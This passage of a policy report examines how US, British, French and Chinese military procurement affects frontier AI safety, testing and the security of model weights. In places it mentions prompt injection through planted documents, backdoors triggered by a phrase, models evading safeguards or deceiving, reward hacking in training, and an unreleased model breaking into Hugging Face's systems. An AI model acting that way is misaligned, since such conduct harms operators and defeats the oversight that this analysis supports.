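Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and approval from three before the armed forces can use them. These examples show how the 2023 text would probably apply.

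| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks a tank chosen by an operator | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx in automatic mode, firing at missiles | No | An operator supervises it, and it defends a crewed ship |
| Drone that searches an area and chooses which tanks to attack | Yes, twice | It selects its own targets and is not defensive |
| AI agent that breaks into enemy networks | No | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |
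| Chatbot that summarizes reports about possible targets | No | It is not a weapon system |

The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, says the directive also doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

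The directive's exclusions matter more to frontier developers than its waivers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model within an autonomous weapon. Officers use these models to summarize, search and plan, and the directive mostly doesn't cover those uses. Its testing rules therefore put pressure on companies that make missiles and drones, but very little on OpenAI or Google.

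Congress may change this. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change." CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues that software that selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under either proposal, a language model inside a system like Maven might have to pass the directive's tests.

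A large language model might also have to meet a requirement that relevant staff can audit and explain the technology. Nobody can fully explain why such a model gives a particular answer. If officials applied this requirement strictly, they would create strong demand for interpretability research, which studies how models arrive at their answers.

### The update ordered in June 2026

NSPM-11, President Trump's June 5 memorandum on AI in national security, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update, and the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change, so Congress could learn of a new version before the public does.

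Senator Ruben Gallego had objected that 90 days was too short to study how a new policy might endanger American troops. The delay could mean officials are doing the analysis he asked for, or only that they disagree about the text.

### What NSPM-11 requires

In the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), Trump orders national security agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt, not just AI in weapons, is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A reliable system performs as required under given conditions. A robust system keeps performing when conditions change, even beyond those its designers intended. A steerable system is one whose internal behavior can be shaped so that it pursues given objectives, and a controllable system can be monitored and corrected.

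This applies to frontier models and comes close to what many safety researchers want. But it is still a weak demand signal, because the memorandum sets no error rate or other threshold at which an agency must reject a model. Defense and intelligence officials had 120 days, until October 3, to send standard testing methods to White House advisers, but the methods may be classified. A developer can't train a model to meet a standard it hasn't seen, although the Pentagon could share the methods privately with its suppliers.

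Banks and hospitals also want models that make fewer mistakes, so most of the demand for predictable AI isn't specifically military. Military demand could matter most for robustness, because few other customers face an enemy trying to deceive and jam their systems at the same time.

### Two meanings of "controllable"

People use "controllable" to mean both obedient and correctable, and these properties can conflict. An obedient system does what its operator tells it to do, while a correctable system lets people see that something is going wrong and stop or change it. NSPM-11 defines controllability as correctability, while its definition of steerability is closer to obedience.

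In a hypothetical case, an officer tells an AI agent to use 20 drones to destroy a column of vehicles and to ignore any recall order, because the enemy has been sending fake ones. Ten minutes later, headquarters learns that the vehicles are carrying refugees and sends a real recall. An agent that simply obeys its operator would continue the attack, while one that always accepts correction would stop. But the second agent would also stop for a fake recall, which the enemy could use to protect a column of tanks.

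A secret code that proves a recall is real would solve part of this problem. It doesn't help if jamming blocks the message, so the designers have to decide what the drones do when they lose contact. If they go home, the enemy can defeat them with a jammer, and if they carry on, nobody can correct a mistake. The directive's limits on time and area would eventually end the attack, but perhaps too late to save the refugees.

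Military customers will probably push harder for obedience than for stop mechanisms, because a commander notices immediately when a system refuses an order, while a missing stop mechanism causes no trouble until someone needs it. The Pentagon's bluntest known request about a model's behavior, the draft clause asking OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", was for obedience. NSPM-11 also bars vendors from changing fielded systems without the government's approval, so the company that best understands a fault may have to wait for permission to fix it.

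The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill puts more weight on people's ability to correct a weapon's actions. According to Liang, it would require autonomous weapons to have a way for people to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. Taken literally, this would rule out the missile Horowitz describes, which nobody can call back, so Congress would have to make an exception or give up a type of weapon that the directive allows.

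### Why a language model is harder to test than a missile

A missile has one job, and engineers understand the physics of its flight and can list most of the factors that affect its performance, such as speed, weather and decoys. A general language model, by contrast, accepts any text. A small change in wording can change its answer, and it may answer the same question differently when asked twice. An enemy can also write some of what the model reads, for example by hiding instructions for the model in a document left for American soldiers to find and scan.

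If the Pentagon wants to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 independent trials in a row without a failure. If p is the failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 trials when p is 0.001. Firing 3,000 missiles would be too expensive, so engineers combine a few launches with simulation, but a language model can answer 3,000 questions in an afternoon.

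But the 3,000 answers are good evidence only if the questions resemble what soldiers will ask in a war, and war produces situations the testers did not foresee. The result also applies only to the version tested. If the developer replaces the model four times a year, the testers have to start again each time. A planning tool with ten kinds of task may need 3,000 trials for each kind.

Testing the model alone can also miss faults elsewhere in the system. NOTUS reports that in the mistaken American strike on an Iranian girls' school, the building had been labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It isn't known whether a language model handled that label, but a model that read it correctly would still have passed on the error. Only a test of the whole system, including its data and users, could have caught it.

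In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying future ones, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The framework could influence developers as DARPA's speech tests did in the 1980s, if the Pentagon shared it with them.

### Enforcement

The written requirements have grown, but the Pentagon has reduced its ability to enforce them. In 2025 it cut its operational test office in half. Under the directive, this office sets standards for realistic testing and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's draft, however, would give the office more to do. The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which could show testers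 what to look for.

The Pentagon is also short of AI policy staff. Oliverio (2026) describes a GAO review in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. In February 2026, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 positions. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan, so the vacancies and unfinished work affect weapons too.

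Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive testing rules. A developer has less reason to invest in passing a test if officials can waive it. But the board can't set aside an act of Congress, so writing the directive's tests into law, as the Senate committee proposes, would make them harder to avoid.

The strategy's 30-day target for fielding new models may leave enough time to check one that fills in travel forms, because the developer has already tested it, automated checks are quick, and most mistakes are easy to fix. Thirty days is too short for realistic trials in which officers use the model under pressure and learn where it fails. The same model can be used in both an office tool and a planning system, so it matters a great deal whether officials require further tests before the more dangerous use.

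There is no public case of a frontier model failing a Pentagon test and then being improved, though classified cases may exist. Such a case would be the best evidence that testing steers developers. The nearest example is Anthropic's work on Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that was a civilian case in which the model was too cautious. Some agencies, such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have bought AI under contracts that don't let them require later tests.

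Anthropic had called Claude too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons before the Pentagon excluded it. The Pentagon objected mainly to a vendor having a veto, and may well have agreed with Anthropic about the technology's reliability. But other developers could conclude that raising doubts about reliability is bad for business.

### The argument for speed

People who want faster fielding have a serious argument. Other countries are developing military AI too, and a new model usually makes fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, so six months of testing may leave soldiers using the less reliable one. Some threats, such as a large missile attack on a ship, leave no time for a person to approve each response. Senator Mike Rounds also told NOTUS that innovation can make a policy outdated within six months.

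Safety engineers reply that a force doesn't gain an advantage from a system it can't rely on. PureSource News quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general, making the same point about NSPM-11: "Speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen." Gallego (2026) adds in his letter to Hegseth that a friendly-fire accident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

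Human supervision may not make up for weak testing. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that when machines work much faster than people can think, supervisors end up approving whatever the machine proposes. Claude reportedly helped with 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers would have shared that work, and the extent of Claude's role is uncertain, but checking each target carefully is hard at that pace.

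The case for speed is strong for office work, where errors do little harm, and for missile defense, where delay can sink a ship. It is much weaker for choosing targets, because a faster strike is of little use to the Pentagon if it hits the wrong building.

### A Senate bill on frontier models

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would apply directly to frontier developers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. These companies would have to disclose cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. They would have to report worrying behavior within seven days of finding it material, and national security incidents within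 72 hours. At least every 90 days, they would also have to certify that their information was still accurate.

The bill's reach could depend on whether an agreement's "worth" means its ceiling or the money obligated under it. The ceilings of the four 2025 agreements are well over the threshold, but the money obligated under OpenAI's by March 2026 is far below it.

An earlier Gillibrand bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would also have companies report deceptive behavior and automated research toward more powerful AI. Safety researchers worry about these problems, but few buyers have asked about them. A company that must tell its customer about deceptive behavior has a commercial reason to train a model not to deceive.

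The October bill also gives developers a reason to test less. Its seven-day reporting period starts only when the company discovers that a problem is material, so a developer that runs fewer tests will have less to report. Congress could fix this by requiring specific tests and disclosure of the results, whatever they show. It has little time to do so this year, because the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the senators would then have to reintroduce it.

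## Classified deployment and the protection of model weights

Buyers that handle classified information need to know that a model works and that nobody has stolen it or tampered with it. The weights, the numbers that training produces, are the part most worth stealing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, explains why. Google reportedly spent nearly $200 million training its Gemini Ultra model, while running a leading model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights avoids the training cost and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

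Military customers face two further risks. An enemy with a copy of the model that American analysts use could privately try millions of inputs until some fooled it. An intruder in the developer's training cluster could alter the model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input, and the flaw would remain when the model was moved to the classified network.

A developer has strong commercial reasons to protect its weights, but it bears only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign army stole a model, the company might lose few customers while the United States lost a military advantage. The government therefore has reason to require better security than a company would choose for itself. Such requirements should be one of the easiest ways for government purchasing to make AI safer.

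### What the approvals cover

Before an agency puts data into a cloud service, officials have to approve the service for data of that sensitivity. Civilian agencies do this through FedRAMP, which the GSA runs. The provider documents its security controls, such as who can log in and how it encrypts files. An independent assessor tests the controls, officials decide whether to authorize the service, and the provider keeps reporting on weaknesses. The strictest level, FedRAMP High, requires more than 400 controls. The traditional process often took a year or more, and since 2025 the GSA has been testing a more automated version meant to take a few months or less.

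The Pentagon adds its own Impact Levels. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, which the provider must keep separate from non-federal customers' data. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Its servers have no connection to the public internet, and the people who run them need security clearances.

Top-secret networks are outside the Impact Levels and follow the intelligence agencies' rules. One of those rules, ICD 705, sets building standards for walls, alarms, entry, soundproofing and shielding against devices that pick up stray electronic signals.

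Approval time at the classified levels varies. Anthropic's approval took 18 months, but the Pentagon approved and installed Claude's replacements in about seven. Developers can save time by using a cloud that Amazon or Microsoft has already taken through the process, since much of the approval carries over. They may then have to change very little about their own security.

### From the training cluster to a secret network

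These approvals all protect the government's data and the systems that hold it, so they protect a copy of the model only while it is on one of those systems. The table follows a typical model from training to a secret network.

| Stage | Where the weights are | Main security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's research cluster | The developer's own |
| Safety tests and fine-tuning | The same cluster, open to more staff | The developer's own |
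| Commercial release | Servers for the public service | The developer's own |
| Use by civilian agencies | An approved cloud | FedRAMP |
| Use in Pentagon offices | An approved cloud | Impact Level 5 |
| Use with secret information | Servers cut off from the internet | Impact Level 6 |
| Work on the next version | The research cluster again | The developer's own |

The original weights stay on the research cluster after the developer delivers a copy to the government. A spy who can't get into the classified network can try to steal much the same model from the research cluster. Approval to handle classified data is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe.

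Pentagon contractors may have to meet a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, on their own computers, but only on those that hold sensitive government information. A developer can keep that information on a separate system and leave its research cluster unchanged. If the Pentagon opens secure sites for training on classified data, government rules will cover the military versions trained there, but the general models they start from will still come from the developers' own clusters. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, whether or not the government buys anything from them.

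### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and proposed five levels of protection for weights. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures | Government-data standard included |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | None |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews | None |
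| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them | NIST SP 800-171 |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers | Protection equal to that for top-secret information |

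The last column does not show that a company with FedRAMP High approval has reached SL4. RAND lists FedRAMP High as only one of many SL4 measures, and the approval has to cover the systems that hold the weights.

A security standard written for government documents can leave out limits on outgoing data, which could slow the theft of model weights. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, and hardware stops the servers from sending out more than 100 kilobytes a second. The servers could still send out about 25,000 tokens of text a second, but a thief would need about 230 days to send out the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought it would be both ineffective and very disruptive.

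They disagreed more about the top levels. Some believed SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

The nonprofit SL5 Task Force is trying to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), applies isolation to training as well as use. The draft borrows heavily from government rules, including ICD 705, but the company's own security chief would approve the building. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it. Government rules have thus influenced thinking about how to protect weights, but as a model to copy rather than a condition of sale.

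### What developers say about their own security

Anthropic adopted stricter protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company expected its coming models to approach a danger threshold in its safety policy. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state, according to the update log for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so ASL-3 falls short of it in at least this respect.

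As of July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommended that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can automate AI research, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says such automation is plausible as soon as early 2027. The target date for its broadest security goal is July 1, 2027, though Anthropic hopes to finish earlier. If it doesn't, its models could become able to automate AI research before it has made the security improvements.

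OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which it had not yet released.

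OpenAI's rule covers unsold models, which government approvals leave out. Developers have their strongest models for weeks or months before selling them, and may never sell some of them. Thiergart and colleagues expect a growing share of a frontier model's value to come from its use in AI research inside the company. The models most worth stealing could then be ones that no agency has bought, and a contract for a delivered model would not protect them.

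Carelessness may also be a problem. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, claims that some researchers still keep weights on their laptops. The talk does not name a company, so this is weak evidence, but any developer that allows this practice would not meet even SL2.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can convey some valuable training methods in a brief conversation. A spy may therefore not need the weights, and guarding the copy on a classified network does not protect these methods.

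### Has government business improved security?

Government business has most clearly changed staffing. For its Pentagon work, for example, OpenAI promised embedded engineers and cleared safety researchers. But their job is to make the deployed system work and monitor its use. None of the contract terms The Intercept describes covers how developers protect their research clusters, although the redacted passages might.

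Government business could probably help most with staff vetting. A private company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as the government investigates people who need clearances. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need government help with this, possibly through classified contracts. But the government normally clears people because they need to see its secrets, so a contract would not automatically provide clearances for the engineers who guard the weights.

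There is better evidence that companies improved security for their own reasons. In 2026, Anthropic built a prototype of its main research systems that worked without an outside connection, mostly to measure how much this would slow its staff. In May, it was skeptical that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The roadmap attributes this work to the risk from "the world's best-resourced attackers" and new goals for data-center security to Anthropic's own construction plans, and it does not mention a government customer. Anthropic also did much of this work while the Pentagon was removing Claude, so a Pentagon sale is an unlikely motive, although the NSA remained a customer.

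Anthropic has also considered confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip, so that even someone who controls the server can't read it. In February 2026, the company listed a study of using it throughout model development as a candidate project, but the study was not one of the two projects it started in April (*Previous goals*, 2026). Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial designs don't protect against physical attacks on the chip, so the technology is not fully ready.

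At OpenAI, the immediate causes were Astra's test results and an accident in which a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI made several safety changes in response to both. Astra's results led the company to test its security controls harder and tighten internal handling, as Tarre reports in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026).

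Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes technology companies proposing ideas for safety measures to the White House "to keep federal contracts flowing". This suggests that the prospect of losing government business can lead developers to offer such measures. But the measures are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they include better protection for model weights.

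### NSPM-11's computing facilities

In NSPM-11, President Trump called for advanced computing facilities with "high security requirements". The White House's *Fact Sheet* describes this as "driving the buildout" of such facilities, but in the memorandum itself Trump asked only for a roadmap, due in early September, and made the facilities dependent on funding from Congress. The facilities are meant to give national security agencies enough computing power, not to house developers' original weights.

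Another part of the memorandum is more relevant to those weights. Trump gave the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies until early October to develop partnerships that help "willing" companies protect their most advanced AI. The White House lists help with vetting staff, joint practice attacks, intelligence about threats and stronger security at data centers. The partnerships also cover distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. If the agencies follow through, the partnerships could improve security at research clusters more than any approval for cloud services. However, a company can turn down the help and still sell to the government.

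The Pentagon could use its purchasing power more directly by refusing to buy a model unless an independent tester had found that the developer's own clusters met a stated security level, such as SL3. It might lose access to the best models unless it exempted or helped companies that were close to meeting that level.

### Do more copies mean more risk?

A classified sale can also make theft more likely, because it puts a copy of the weights in another place. RAND warns that good security at one site is no help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. A developer selling to several agencies may have copies on several networks, each maintained by different staff.

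The usual reply is that weights are much harder to steal from isolated networks. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights have a 5 percent chance of being stolen from the research cluster each year, and a 0.1 percent chance of being stolen from each of three classified sites. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 5.3 percent, compared with 18.5 percent if the classified copies were as exposed as the original. The reply holds if the classified sites are that secure. But even perfect protection for the three copies would leave the total risk at 5 percent, while halving the risk at the research cluster would reduce it to 2.8 percent.

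Isolating a classified network doesn't stop insiders from stealing what is on it. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large number of files from the NSA's classified systems in 2013, and a portable drive can now hold several terabytes. The developer may also be unable to monitor the copy of its model on a classified network. Anthropic could not access Claude once it was on the Pentagon's systems, so it might learn of a theft there only if the government told it.

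### What secrecy costs

Developers have good reason to keep some security details secret, because publishing their defenses would help attackers plan. But secrecy makes it hard to check whether government business has improved security. For example, NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration had not released its framework for advanced models by mid-October, so it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

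Anthropic's policy shows how secrecy can limit outside review. The company promises an external review when a report on its most capable models omits information needed to judge the risk. The reviewers see almost everything, but Anthropic can withhold what the law forbids it to share, which could include classified work. Reviewers without a clearance might then be unable to check any security measures the government had influenced.

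Developers could disclose more without helping attackers. They could publish the RAND level that an outside tester found at their research clusters, the date of the test and whether it covered unreleased models. If companies reached higher levels soon after winning classified work, and similar companies without such work did not, that would be fairly good evidence that government purchasing protects weights.

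## Britain, France and China as buyers

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the United States, which has the world's largest military budget and most of the leading AI developers. Britain pays for AI safety research directly, France buys from a developer small enough for a state contract to matter, and China's armed forces can download strong domestic models for free. These differences help show which findings apply only to the United States.

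### Safety research in Britain

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research, is putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a program that began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The program's original goal was to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" checking what the AI proposed before anyone acted on it. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a nonprofit that would develop the specialized AI needed for this approach.

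ARIA canceled that award in November 2025. David Dalrymple, who then ran the program, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and many of the capabilities he had meant to pay for would probably arrive "by default". The government wanted a safety-relevant skill and had the money for it, but decided that commercial developers would supply it anyway. This supports the view that such skills come mostly from general progress.

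The £18 million went instead to open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis, Ammann gives another reason for the change: international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

The tools could still influence frontier models. Developers need hard training tasks, and ARIA is offering tasks in which a model must write code and prove that the code is correct. A model in training can sometimes pass a set of tests by cheating, but cheating is much harder with a proof, which has to cover every case. ARIA doesn't have to buy anything from developers to influence their models this way, but developers have to choose to use the tasks. Their models already write very long proofs, so ARIA's main contribution may be good specifications for systems that few people have tried to verify.

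In May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) invited proposals for a £20 million cybersecurity effort. Each building team gets about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to produce security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build, one for an independent team to attack the result, and one to review it and choose a harder target. ARIA had planned to fund three to six building teams, and the program page now lists eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The first cycle was due to start on September 1, and no results from the attacks appear to be public yet.

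Britain's AI Security Institute runs a separate fund, the Alignment Project, for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applicants competed for the grants. One went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Another grant supports Stanford physicists who want to make it easier to predict which solution a model will settle on during training.

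These projects have had little time to produce findings, and the funding may be irregular. The AI Security Institute had promised to open another round in the summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Companies help pay for the Alignment Project, so it is not purely a government demand signal. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million (roughly $7.7 million), about a fifth of the total. That is almost four times what the Pentagon had obligated to OpenAI by March 2026 under its 2025 agreement. The contribution suggests that OpenAI wants the research done, but it doesn't commit the company to using the findings.

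### What the Ministry of Defence buys

British defense purchases look much more like American ones. In December 2025, the Ministry of Defence signed a £240.6 million agreement with Palantir for software licenses and support. The software analyzes data to support "strategic, tactical and live operational decision making".

| | Value | Period | What Britain pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mid-2024 to late 2027 | Research, open-source tools and verified software |
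| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly from companies and philanthropists | First round | Research by 60 teams |
| Palantir agreement | £240.6 million | April 2026 to March 2029 | Licenses and support for an existing product |

The Palantir agreement is worth almost three times as much as the two research programs together. This comparison is rough because it sets research grants against a product purchase, and it covers only one supplier. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, counts at least £992 million that the British government has spent or agreed to spend with Palantir across all departments.

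The ministry's previous agreement with Palantir was worth £75 million over three years, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* (2023). The average annual value has therefore risen from £25 million to about £80 million. The ministry awarded the new agreement without competition. Luke Pollard, a defense minister, told Parliament that no other supplier could meet the technical need and that the ministry had to stay compatible with its existing systems, as UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award* reports. The compatibility argument is reasonable, but the ministry's earlier purchases helped create that need for compatibility. As in the United States, the most dependable military demand goes to an integrator.

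Palantir has also influenced the buyer. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, report that the company led a private review of how the ministry buys software. The review recommended less paperwork, lighter scrutiny of new deals and expanding existing contracts without fresh competition, and the ministry rejected only one of its 35 recommendations outright. Some of this advice may be good, since an experienced supplier can see real faults in a purchasing system, but following it will make it harder for the ministry to use competition to ask for something different.

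Outsiders can't check whether the Ministry of Defence's £240m contract with Palantir requires anything relevant to safety. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) reports that the law requires departments to publish such contracts within 90 days or say publicly why they are withholding them, and that the ministry did neither.

A civilian program comes closer to buying a safety-relevant skill. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government used frontier AI in two pilots to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its own systems, and decided in October to extend the work. This rewards models that are good at cyber defense, but software companies already pay for the same skill, so Britain is adding to existing demand and probably not changing its direction.

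### France and Mistral

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that trains general models. The agreement gives access to Mistral's models, software and services to all the armed services and to public research bodies such as the aerospace laboratory ONERA. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement, and the models run on infrastructure that France controls. The ministry did not announce a price, and a framework agreement mainly sets the terms for later orders.

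Mistral is much smaller than its American competitors. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Mistral's annualized revenue had passed $400 million and that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, expected more than €1 billion for the year. A contract paying $100 million a year, the maximum annual average under each of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, would equal a quarter of that annualized revenue, compared with 0.2 percent of OpenAI's.

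France probably spends far less than that on Mistral. When the government set up AMIAD in 2024, it planned a total budget of about €300 million a year for the agency. If a tenth of that went to Mistral, the €30 million would be about 3 percent of €1 billion, making the ministry an important customer but not a dominant one. The shipping company CMA CGM agreed in 2025 to spend €100 million with Mistral over five years, or €20 million a year.

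This larger share has not visibly changed Mistral's general models. The clearest sign of military adaptation is Mistral's partnership with Helsing, a European defense company, announced in February 2025. The two companies planned models that combine images, language and actions, so that military machines could interpret their surroundings and communicate with operators. The framework agreement came almost a year later, so it can't have caused the partnership, though Mistral may already have expected military customers. As with Anduril and OpenAI, the military data and requirements came through a company that builds weapons.

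The lack of public signs that Mistral has adapted its models for the French military is only weak evidence that it hasn't. The agreement is recent, and Mistral could be fine-tuning models that only the military will see. France's stated priority was control over its data and systems, which Mistral can provide by installing an ordinary model on French servers. The ministry may be paying mostly for independence from American suppliers, in which case the agreement would affect whether Mistral survives more than what its models can do.

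Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so outsiders could test for some of the ways defense work might influence them. They could ask successive releases the same questions about French military terms and planning, and similar questions about civilian logistics. If scores jumped only on the military questions, that would suggest defense work had affected the general models. Nobody outside the government can run this test on a classified model such as Claude Gov.

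### What Chinese procurement notices show

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its requests and contract awards online. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has used them to study what the PLA wants from AI and who supplies it.

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among about 66,000 procurement records from 2020. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) was buying autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis tools, predictive maintenance, electronic warfare systems, simulations, command aids and target recognition software. The paper estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded since 2010.

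A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts. The organizations that won the most contracts were state-owned defense groups and established research institutes, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 were "nontraditional" vendors with no declared state ownership. Two-thirds of those vendors were founded after 2010. The PLA therefore buys from many young companies, although few of them train frontier models.

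These notices are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has, because they don't show whether anyone could meet a request or whether a product worked after the contract was awarded. The most sensitive purchases are secret, and searches for AI terms also pick up ordinary software that vendors have labeled as AI. The notices rarely identify the model underneath a product. The 2025 study ends in December 2024, a month before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1, so it provides little evidence of how the PLA uses models released since then.

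Reuters looked at later tenders and reported in October 2025 that it had found about a dozen from PLA bodies that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Those mentions show interest in DeepSeek's models but don't show that DeepSeek received any money.

### Adapting a model without paying its developer

A military laboratory that wants a model to sort radar reports can download an open model's weights and copy them to a computer with no internet connection. It can then fine-tune the copy on a few thousand reports its analysts have labeled. The laboratory pays for chips, electricity and staff, or pays an integrator to do the work. The developer gets no fee, sees none of the data and may never learn that the military version exists.

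In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT from an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta did not help them, and its license prohibited military use, but it had no practical way to enforce that ban. The researchers had reportedly fine-tuned the model on only about 100,000 military dialogue records, and there is no sign that the PLA put it into service.

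An open model's developer therefore has little financial reason to respond to military demand, however large. It may still have other reasons, since a company can sell support or hosting to military customers, and China's government has many ways to pressure a domestic company without buying from it. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not verify this, and the official's government was competing with China in AI. If the claim is true, DeepSeek's staff could have learned what the PLA needs, but that would not show that they trained a model differently.

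An army can now rely on open models without accepting much weaker performance. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, two recent Chinese open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. For many military tasks, that delay probably matters less than good data and integration.

### Buyer size, safety funding and open models

The French case suggests that accounting for a larger share of a developer's revenue is not enough to let a government change the developer's general model, at least not quickly or visibly. The Pentagon's position is unusual because it could exclude Anthropic and replace it with OpenAI, Google or xAI. France has no second domestic developer of Mistral's standing, so excluding Mistral would probably leave the ministry dependent on foreign models or on whatever it could maintain itself. This makes France's threat to exclude its supplier weaker than the Pentagon's,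 even though France is a more important customer.

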